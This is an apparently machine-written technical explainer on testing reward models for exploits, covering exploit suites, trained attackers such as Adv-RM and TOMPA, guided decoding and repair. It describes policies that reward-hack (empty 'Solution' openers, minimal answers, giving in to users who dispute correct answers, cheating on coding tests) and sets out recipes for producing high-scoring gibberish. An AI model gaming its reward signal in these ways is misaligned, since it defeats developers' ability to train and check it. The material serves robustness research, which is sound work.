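# Testing reward models with adaptive attacks and with exploits transferred from other models

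## What a reward model exploit is and two ways to test for one

A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments, which are too slow and costly to collect for every training response. Training makes the language model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring responses, so a systematic mistake in the scores can lead the policy to consistently produce worse responses. Robustness testers look for such mistakes, ideally before a policy has trained on them.

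### How a reward model learns and how a policy uses it

The training data consist of preference pairs. A human or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected one). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe, which rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one:

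$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$ over the data. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the difference to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the original two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

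This formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a score has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the score of text unlike anything in the training pairs, so that score depends on what the model learned from other text.

Policy training then runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy toward the higher-scoring ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the usual objective as

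$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{SFT})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{SFT}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty can be small even when the policy has moved far. For example, the main PPO runs of Malik and colleagues use $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, if the starting model would give a response once in a million tries, a policy that always gives it receives a penalty of 0.05 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.7 points. If the reward model mistakenly gives that response two extra points, the gain exceeds the penalty.

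Reward models also select outputs, which doesn't require training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model.

### Scalar models, process models and judges

The scorer in the formulas above is a scalar reward model, which gives one number to a whole response. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the final step as a product $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response and $w$ is a learned vector.

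A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, usually in mathematics, and a rule then combines the step scores into one reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) examined two families of open models, using the last step's score as the reward for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 would get a reward of 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

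A judge is a language model that grades responses in words. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The natural measure of failure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Other judges compare two responses and name the better one, which again yields a preference pair.

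### What counts as an exploit

An exploit needs two measures of quality, because a high score is a mistake only if the response is in fact bad. The second measure is the gold score, the best available estimate of true quality. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when it yields two responses to the same prompt for which

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{gold}(x,y_1) < R_{gold}(x,y_2)$$

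The reward model and the gold score rank the two responses in opposite order, and $y_1$ is the exploit. In simulated experiments, a larger reward model supplies the gold score. With real reward models, human annotators or strong language models approximate it. The ranking can flip by chance when two responses are nearly equal in quality, so Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter definition for their simulations. It requires the exploit to score above the average ordinary response on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold score.

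Researchers adapt the definition to what they are testing, so their attack success rates aren't directly comparable. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses and counted a success when the edited response outscored the chosen one. For a yes/no judge, a single wrong answer that the judge accepts counts as a success.

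Standard benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks ordinary responses correctly. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing earns about 25%. Most of the responses come from 20 language models, which either answered normally or were prompted to make errors. High accuracy on the benchmark means that mistakes are rare in this kind of text, but it doesn't show how many exist in the much larger space of unsampled text or how hard they are to find. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization during training moves a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features can dominate the score.

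Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results in best-of-16 sampling, which only picks among ordinary responses. In PPO training, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

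In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that creative-writing judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once peaked higher under the gold evaluator. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

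A more accurate reward model is not necessarily more robust to attack, either. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter version of the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1 and the 3-billion-parameter version scores 74.7. Tamber and colleagues searched for small character and word edits that would raise a rejected response's score above the chosen one's, and succeeded in 84% of cases on the larger model and 57% on the smaller.

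### Replaying a suite or running a search

The easier way to test for exploits is to collect them once and replay them on every model. Zhao and colleagues used an exploit suite of only ten strings, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", and submitted each as the entire answer to questions from five benchmarks. On one benchmark, the open model Qwen2.5-72B marked "Thought process:" correct for 67% of questions, GPT-4o for 29% and Claude 4 for 0.5%.

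RewardHackBench, Liu and colleagues' suite, is more elaborate, with 1,203 pairs in 13 patterns. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote each good response to contain one flaw, such as a missing caveat or an invented authority, while keeping its length and structure. Law students supervised by attorneys then checked the pairs. Eight scalar reward models ranked the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Accuracy varied widely around these averages, and one model ranked only 21% of pairs correctly when the flaw was a missing caveat.

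A suite like this takes little compute to run, gives the same result each time, and tests every model on the same questions. However, it can only include exploits that someone has already thought of or found on another model. An exploit found on another model is called a transferred attack, and it works on the new model only if the two models share a flaw.

The alternative is an adaptive attack, a search run against the particular model under test. The tester changes responses and keeps what raises the score, either by editing text directly or by training a second language model to write exploits. This takes a lot of computation. Tamber and colleagues' search scored 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 texts for a single response. Their gradient-guided version took about a day on one H100 processor for each reward model. Training one attacker took Bukharin and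 colleagues about 12 hours on 16 A100 processors.

The outcome also depends on the search budget. Against a document-search model, the full search by Tamber and colleagues succeeded 99.7% of the time, while a smaller version succeeded 72% of the time. A low success rate may therefore reflect a robust model or a weak search. Because the exploits are made separately for each model, two models' success rates are comparable only if the searches used the same method and budget.

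The two tests also differ in the access to the model they need to produce exploits. A suite needs none, since its items exist before testing begins. Most searches need scores, meaning that the tester can submit any text and read the result. A judge that returns only yes or no gives such a search little guidance, because a near miss gets the same answer as a hopeless attempt. The most demanding searches need gradients, which a tester with the model's weights can compute to find which change to the text should raise the score fastest.

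More access to a reward model does not guarantee a stronger attack. Tamber and colleagues started from 100 prompts on which their scalar model ranked every response correctly. Gradient-guided token swaps fooled the model in 95% of cases, after an average of 94 steps. Word swaps proposed by a separate language model, which had only the scores as feedback, fooled it in 99% of cases, after an average of 49 steps.

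The two tests can disagree, as this invented example shows. Suppose a suite holds 1,000 exploits of familiar types, such as padding, flattery and false citations. Reward model A ranks the good response higher in 950 cases and reward model B in 800. A tester then searches for exploits against each model with the same budget, starting from wrong answers to 100 questions. On model A, the search soon finds a closing sentence, "I have checked this result twice." Asked how many days February has in a leap year, model A scores "29" at 2.1 and "28" at 0.4, but it scores "28" with the extra sentence at 2.6. The sentence lifts the wrong answer above the right one on 90 of the 100 questions. On model B, the search's best result is 35. No item in the suite contained that sentence, so model A's 95% score did not measure its weakness to it.

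In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed that random gibberish did not fool the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, but gibberish from an adaptive attack did. They first gave it random strings of tokens, in effect a crude fixed suite. The strings averaged −3.4 points against +17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5, and none beat its reference. They then trained a language model to find high-scoring gibberish, using only the reward model's scores. In two versions of this attack, the gibberish averaged +33.6 and +43.8, and 97.6% and 100% of the responses outscored the reference answer to the same prompt.

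### The policy as a searcher

A policy in training works much like an adaptive attacker with access to scores. It tries responses, receives rewards and repeats what worked, thousands of times against one particular reward model. Tamber and colleagues therefore describe it as an adaptive adversary. The ten strings in the fixed suite from Zhao and colleagues originated in such a run. A policy that was supposed to learn reasoning collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens, openers like "Solution" with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting these.

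As optimization continues, the reward model's score can keep rising while the gold score levels off or falls. This is the standard account in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a policy reached a gold rating of 803 (on the Elo scale used in chess) but had dropped to 501 by step 460. Some developers plan for this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, puts the stage with a learned reward last, to shorten the time the model is optimized against a reward it can game.

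Still, an ordinary policy usually searches for exploits less effectively than a dedicated attacker. It starts from sensible text, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away, whereas Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. Bukharin and colleagues compared the two on three leading scalar reward models, with human annotators supplying the gold score. Policies trained for three times as long as was useful produced successful exploits in 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 79% to 100% for purpose-trained attackers. Many exploits that a search can find may therefore never appear in a normal training run.

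Training a policy can also reveal an exploit that a direct search misses. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, a gradient search for token strings that would raise the Qwen process reward model's scores lowered them instead. But a policy trained on the same model's rewards still exploited it by writing minimal text with too little substance to contain an error.

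## Training an attacker model against one reward model

A language model can learn to write exploits by reinforcement learning, just as a policy learns to write good answers, but it needs a different reward. If the reward were only the target reward model's score, the attacker could do well by writing good answers, which aren't exploits. This limited the ordinary policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained for too long and used as attackers. In their simulated setup, such an over-optimized policy often wrote decent answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, and only about 8% of its attacks succeeded.

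Training an attacker therefore requires a way to exclude good answers. Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method, lowers the attacker's reward when a second reward model also gives the response a high score. TOMPA, which produced the gibberish results in the previous section, scrambles the attacker's output before passing it to the reward model, so normal writing becomes nonsense.

### The Adv-RM reward

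Adv-RM needs a target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. It writes four responses to each prompt, and each response earns

$$R_{adv}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

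The reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three and makes responses that score above that average more likely.

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to that prompt. A response must beat this average to enter the first case, where the attacker's reward increases when the target's score rises or the second model's score falls. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, the weight on the second model's score, so a one-point fall in that score raises the reward as much as a rise of 8 to 12 points in the target's score.

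With a large $\lambda$, the attacker earns the most from responses that the second model scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues also considered a simpler design that rewards any disagreement between the two models, but they noted that the models can give a response different scores that are both high. Such a response is probably good.

The constant $C$ is meant to give responses below the threshold a lower reward than those above it. The paper sets $C$ to −25, which is a penalty only if $C$ is added, so the sign in the formula appears to be a mistake, and the intended effect is a deduction of 25 points. The reward for a penalized response still includes the target's score, so responses closer to the threshold earn more and the attacker can improve gradually.

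An invented example shows what each part does. It uses $\lambda = 10$, a threshold of 0.2 and a deduction of 25 points. The last two columns give the reward with equal weight on both models ($\lambda = 1$) and with no threshold.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Full reward | Equal weights | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | −8.0 | 0.1 | −8.0 |
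| Good answer that the target overrates | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | **3.0** | −1.5 |
| Exploit | 0.5 | −2.0 | **20.5** | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Text that both models score badly | −2.0 | −3.0 | −27.0 | −27.0 | **28.0** |

Under the full reward, the exploit earns by far the most. With equal weights, the overrated good answer earns the most. With no threshold, the attacker earns the most by writing text that both models correctly score low.

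In the simulated setup, the full method succeeded in 92.9% of cases under the strict criterion from the previous section. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights and to 0% without the threshold.

### Filtering the attacker's output

Even a well-trained attacker writes some responses that aren't exploits, so Adv-RM filters the attacker's output. A response passes if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses from the starting model (a z-score above 1.96). If ordinary values averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 9, the cutoff would be about 17.6, and the exploit in the table, at 20.5, would exceed it. When ordinary values follow a bell curve, about one ordinary response in 40 exceeds the cutoff. Removing the filter lowered the success rate from 92.9% to 73.3%.

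The filter and the strict success criterion both use a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations. The filter applies it to the disagreement between the two reward models, which the tester can compute for any text, while the criterion applies it to the gold score, which the attacker never receives. The filter works only to the extent that strong disagreement indicates poor quality.

In a simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, the correlation between the disagreement value and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so moderate disagreement barely predicted quality. Among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. Two reward models can differ over an ordinary answer for many harmless reasons, but when one scores a response above average and the other scores it extremely low, the response is usually bad.

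### Results in simulation

The simulation followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to provide the gold score, relabeled a set of preference pairs with it, and trained two smaller scalar reward models on the new labels. The two models shared a base model and training data, and differed only in the random seed that set the data order. One served as the target and the other as the second model.

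The attacker wrote four responses per prompt, and the method submitted the one with the highest disagreement value. These attacks succeeded on every test prompt, even under the strict criterion. TextFooler, a 2020 method that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the ordinary criterion and on none under the strict one. StyleAdv, which rewrites text in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, never succeeded. Both methods were built to change the output of text classifiers while keeping the meaning of the text. A synonym swap rarely makes a response much worse, and an exploit requires a large drop in quality. TextFooler succeeded only on pairs close enough in quality for a small change to flip their order.

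The experiment also suggests that Adv-RM can work when two reward models differ very little. These two differed only in their random seed, and the attacker still found text that one scored above average and the other scored far below average. Some weaknesses of a reward model therefore arise by chance in training rather than from its data.

### Results on three published reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the top scalar reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The second model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward for the attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and an unpublished in-house reward model for the attack on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward itself.

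Four human annotators and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged whether the attacks succeeded. The annotators compared 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could mark two responses as similar in quality. The language models judged attacks on 128 held-out prompts. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

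| Target | Attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
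| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM had the highest success rate for every combination of target and judge. It also found a different weakness in each model. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Although NVIDIA developed both Nemotron models, the attacks did not transfer between them, and an exploit suite collected from one would have missed the main weakness of the other. The weaknesses also differ in severity. A repeated prompt contains no answer, whereas a response without punctuation may still be informative, though the annotators usually preferred the alternative.

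### How the choice of judge changes the result

Humans judged the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B successful in 83% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 71% and Llama 405B in 24%. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the human and Llama 405B figures, since their standard errors are about 5 and 4 percentage points.

Bukharin and colleagues warn that a judge may underestimate the success rate because the exploit also fools the judge. The table contains a hint of this. Llama 405B belongs to the same family as the base model of Llama-Nemotron 70B, and its success rates for the two targets with different bases were 99% and 82%. If models from one family share weaknesses, a judge from the target's family would overlook some of the exploits. The type of exploit is another possible explanation, because a few lines of gibberish inside a long text are easier to overlook than a response that only repeats the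 prompt. Three targets are too few to separate the two explanations.

A judge can also overestimate an attack's success rate. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, TextFooler's success rate against Skywork-Gemma was 56%, nearly three times the rate based on human judgments. With Llama 405B as the judge, it was 2%.

The choice of judge matters most when comparing reward models. Under Llama 405B's verdicts, Llama-Nemotron 70B looks by far the most robust of the three, with an attack success rate of 24% against 82% for Nemotron 340B. Under the human verdicts, the rates are 83% and 79%, a difference well within sampling error. Reports of attack success rates on real reward models should therefore name the judge and preferably include a sample of human verdicts. The ranking of the three attack methods is more reliable, because Adv-RM came first under all three judges.

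### TOMPA and the scrambled output

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*) presents the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which changes the connection between the attacker and the reward model.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model's vocabulary gives every token a number. Models from different developers use different numbering, so the same number may stand for a common English word in one vocabulary and a fragment of computer code in another. In normal policy training, the system turns the policy's token numbers into text and then splits the text into the reward model's own tokens. TOMPA skips this step. It passes the attacker's numbers through a fixed mapping $\Phi$ and gives the result directly to the reward model:

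$$\tilde{R} = R\big(x, [\Phi(o_1), \Phi(o_2), \ldots, \Phi(o_T)]\big)$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_T$ are the token numbers that the attacker wrote in response to prompt $x$.

Zhang and colleagues used two mappings. The identity mapping leaves every token number unchanged, which scrambles the text because the two models' vocabularies differ. They used it for an attacker built on Qwen3-8B against a Llama-based reward model, and for a Llama attacker against a Qwen-based one. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so any number beyond Llama's range becomes the largest valid one.

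The other mapping is a random permutation of the vocabulary, chosen once and kept for the whole run. It allows an attack even when the attacker and the reward model share a vocabulary, as with a Qwen attacker and a Qwen-based reward model. Both mappings have to stay fixed. If a mapping changed between responses, the same attacker token would turn into different reward model tokens, and the attacker couldn't learn which of its tokens raise the score.

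The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The attacker writes eight responses to a prompt, and the algorithm measures how far each score $R_i$ lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. $A_i$ depends only on differences within the group, so the attacker can learn from very bad responses. If eight responses average −17 with a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores −15 gets an $A_i$ of +2, as it would if all the scores were 30 points higher.

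During training, TOMPA uses the target's score as the only feedback, with no second reward model or separate measure of quality. In principle, the attacker could learn the mapping and use it to encode good answers, which would raise the score without producing an exploit. This didn't happen in these runs. The outputs were plainly meaningless, so there was little need for a judge to confirm that they were bad.

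TOMPA also drops the KL penalty, which would have held the attacker near its starting point. Normal writing reaches the reward model as nonsense, so at the start of training the attacker's scores averaged about −17 on the Llama-based reward model and −15 on the Qwen-based one.

### How the gibberish reached high scores

The attacker trained for ten passes over 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, generating eight responses per prompt each time, for a total of 800,000 scored responses. On the Llama-based model, the average score rose slowly for the first 500 steps, then quickly once the attacker had found token patterns that raised it. Within 1,500 steps, the average score exceeded that of GPT-5's answers.

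Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 100 new prompts with eight responses each. The table gives average scores, including those from the previous section for the Llama-based model.

| Target | GPT-5 answers | Random tokens | TOMPA, identity mapping | TOMPA, random permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-based (8B) | +17.48 | −3.42 | +33.64 | +43.78 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen-based (8B) | +8.12 | −7.94 | +16.86 | +14.81 |

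On the Qwen-based model, 97.9% of responses with the identity mapping and 92.9% with the random permutation outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, compared with 1% of random sequences. In the permutation run, at least one of the eight responses beat GPT-5's answer on 94 of the 100 prompts. This comparison is more demanding than Adv-RM's, which uses the average response of an 8-billion-parameter chat model as its threshold.

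The random permutation led to higher scores than the identity mapping on one reward model and lower scores on the other. The attackers also differed between the runs, so the mapping may not be the cause. A single run finds a pattern that works, but not necessarily the best one. A tester who ran only the identity mapping on the Llama-based model would have reported about 34 points, 10 fewer than the other run reached.

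The winning outputs consisted of a few fragments repeated many times. Against the Qwen-based model, they mixed Chinese phrases and short Arabic words with programming terms such as "assertNotNull." When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one attacker wrote such a string, which scored +15.56, while GPT-5's story scored +14.38. Against the Llama-based model, the outputs were mostly reserved tokens, which are spare vocabulary entries that ordinary text doesn't contain.

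Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses at 256-token intervals and rescored them. Below 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave low or negative scores. On the Llama-based model, the score was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and over +30 at the full 2,048. The researchers conclude that the patterns work only in long enough responses. But truncating a response also changes its final tokens, and scalar reward models commonly compute the score from the model's internal state at the end of the response, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Either way, testing only short gibberish strings would have missed this weakness.

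### What Adv-RM can miss

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an exploit if all the reward models score it highly. The formula steers the attacker away from such text. With $\lambda = 10$, an exploit that both models score at 2 gets 2 − 20 = −18, less than the ordinary good answer in the earlier example. Adv-RM is likely to miss widespread faults, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because many reward models learn from similar preference data.

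Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for this gap in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained their own attacker and compared its exploits with Adv-RM's by retraining a scalar reward model on each set separately, then training policies with each retrained model. Policies trained with the Adv-RM version gave in more often to users who disputed a correct answer (47.6% against 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B) and cheated more often on coding tests (36.4% against 32.3%). The gaps were similar for two other policy models. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weakness on such exploits to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same training data. The differences are consistent but small, and they measure the behavior of the resulting policies rather than the exploits themselves.

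Beigi and colleagues train the attacker with a small classifier, the auditor, instead of a second reward model. The auditor takes the target's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good. The attacker's reward is the target's score plus a weighted $\log A$. The value of $\log A$ is close to zero when $A$ is high (−0.1 at $A = 0.9$) and strongly negative when $A$ is low (−4.6 at $A = 0.01$). The attacker and the auditor train against each other, so the attacker has to keep finding exploits that the auditor can't yet detect.

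The auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, and Beigi and colleagues select them with two measurements. The first is how far the attacker's response outscores the chosen response, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. If the chosen response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the attacker's 4, this excess is 2. The second compares two directions in the target's internal representation, the one from the rejected response to the attacker's and the one from the rejected response to the chosen one. Their cosine is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The final value is the excess times one minus the cosine. The response in the example gets 0.2 if the cosine is 0.9, which looks like a real improvement, and 1.8 if the cosine is 0.1, which looks like an exploit. This method requires access to the target's internals, whereas Adv-RM needs only scores.

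In mathematics, a tester can replace the second reward model with a direct check of correctness. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained an attacker to rewrite correct solution steps. The attacker earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks the new step against the reference solution, for example by simplifying both expressions or evaluating them at the same points. It also checks that the new step resembles the old one in length and wording, which rules out gibberish. Because the correctness check doesn't use a reward model, the attacker can find an error even if every available process reward model would accept it.

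The attacker and the process reward model take turns training, five updates each, so the target isn't fixed. The attacker's errors became subtler over time. On one dice problem, it miscounted the odd faces after 500 training steps. After 3,000, it averaged two probabilities, 2/6 and 1/6, to get 1/4. The arithmetic was correct, but the two cases weren't equally likely. It should have used the weights given in the same solution step, 1/3 and 2/3, which yield 2/9.

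An attacker model can only test a reward model on errors that the attacker can produce. After training, the process reward model of Juneja and colleagues still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as a test for alternating series applied to a series whose terms don't alternate. They suspect that their 8-billion-parameter attacker rarely produced such errors.

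### What TOMPA can miss

TOMPA doesn't depend on a second model, so it can find patterns that every reward model would score highly. But it can't easily find the exploits that worry developers most in ordinary training, such as flattery and padding, because its mapping turns readable text into nonsense before the reward model scores it. To find them, the attacker would first have to learn the mapping.

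The gibberish that TOMPA finds may never appear in an ordinary training run. A policy's output normally passes through text, which the reward model may split into different tokens, and some systems block reserved tokens. A tester therefore needs a reward model that accepts token IDs, so this form of the attack wouldn't work on a hosted service that accepts only text.

The KL penalty is a further obstacle. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

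$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model. Juneja and colleagues derive this form for their own attacker. TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model by about 16 points. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, that advantage multiplies the probability by about $e^{323}$. Now suppose the starting model gave each of the 2,048 tokens a chance of one in 1,000. The probability of the whole sequence would be about $e^{-14{,}147}$, and no realistic advantage in score would make up for it.

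Repetition weakens this protection because a language model gives a high probability to a pattern continuing once it has appeared several times. If the starting model gave each token a 90% chance, the whole sequence would have a probability of about $e^{-216}$, and the higher score would outweigh the penalty. The policy would still have to produce the pattern during training, which is unlikely when it starts from sensible text and short versions of the pattern score badly. The penalty therefore makes this kind of gibberish unlikely in normal training but doesn't rule it out.

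Beigi and colleagues kept a KL penalty in their attacker's reward to keep its language plausible and prevent degenerate text that scores highly. Such an attacker explores text closer to what a real policy would produce, while TOMPA covers text that a policy could reach only if the penalty failed or a developer left it out.

Adv-RM and TOMPA also tend to settle on a few patterns. TOMPA's outputs collapsed into narrow repetition, and Bukharin and colleagues describe their exploits as not very diverse. This happens because training makes a pattern more likely each time it earns a reward, which gives the attacker little incentive to explore others. Juneja and colleagues counter this narrowing with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Without such measures, a tester who wants to find several weaknesses may need to run the search several times.

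## Finding weaknesses by guided decoding, beam search and gradients

A tester can also search a reward model without training an attacker. The simplest way is to try every response that is one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer. That took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. This search covers every one-token response, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token responses, so to find longer exploits the tester needs a rule for choosing which texts to try.

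### Decoding steered by the reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among likely continuations. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) steer these choices with the scores of a scalar reward model. Their method, REFORM, searches for exploits, here meaning bad responses that score higher than the chosen response in a preference pair. It also searches for good responses that score lower than the rejected one.

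REFORM needs a preference dataset, the reward model's scores and two policies. One policy learns from the dataset as it is and generates the good responses, while the other learns from the same dataset with the labels swapped and generates the bad ones. REFORM assumes that every response from the second policy is bad, so it doesn't need a gold score during the search.

At each position, the policy lists its five most likely next tokens. REFORM attaches each of them to the unfinished response and scores the result. When it is looking for exploits, it prefers the token with the highest value of

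$$R(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is the candidate token, $\pi^-$ is the policy with swapped labels, and $\alpha$ is the weight on fluency. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If they bring the score to 1.0, 1.2 and 2.9, their values are 0.31, 0.00 and 0.60, so the least likely candidate has the highest value.

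To find good responses that are underrated, REFORM searches for low scores instead. The paper's formula for this seems to have a sign error, since it minimizes the sum of the score and the log probability, which would favor unlikely tokens. The published code favors likely tokens, and it samples among the five candidates instead of always taking the best.

The procedure is weak because it scores unfinished text, whereas the reward model was trained on complete responses. A token that raises the score now may also lead to a sentence that lowers it later. Averaging the final score over all possible continuations would be better but would require far too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier work that found the partial score was a usable substitute.

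A finished response counts as a failure only if its score reverses the order of the original pair. For a question about stealing personal data, the two responses in the dataset scored 3.4 and 2.8, while a harmful response from REFORM, full of misspellings, scored 6.0. A garbled refusal to suggest a shampoo prank scored −3.6, below the rejected response, which suggested dirt or cat litter and scored 0.7.

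Pathmanathan and Huang tested the search on 512 examples from each of two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU Beavertails, with reward models based on Mistral 7B. REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward models underrated than random rewriting or a language model that altered named attributes. It had no clear advantage at finding exploits, which matter more when a policy trains on the scores. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the limit of five candidate tokens. With ten or more, the search found more exploits, but they were less readable.

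### Repairing the reward model with 5% of its data

REFORM then uses the failures to repair the reward model. It starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, meaning those where the chosen response beats the rejected one by the widest margin. Earlier work had suggested that such pairs influence training the most. Each selected pair can yield two new pairs, one with an exploit as the rejected response and one with an underrated good response as the chosen response. This enlarged the Helpful-Harmless training set by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang then trained a new reward model from scratch on the larger set.

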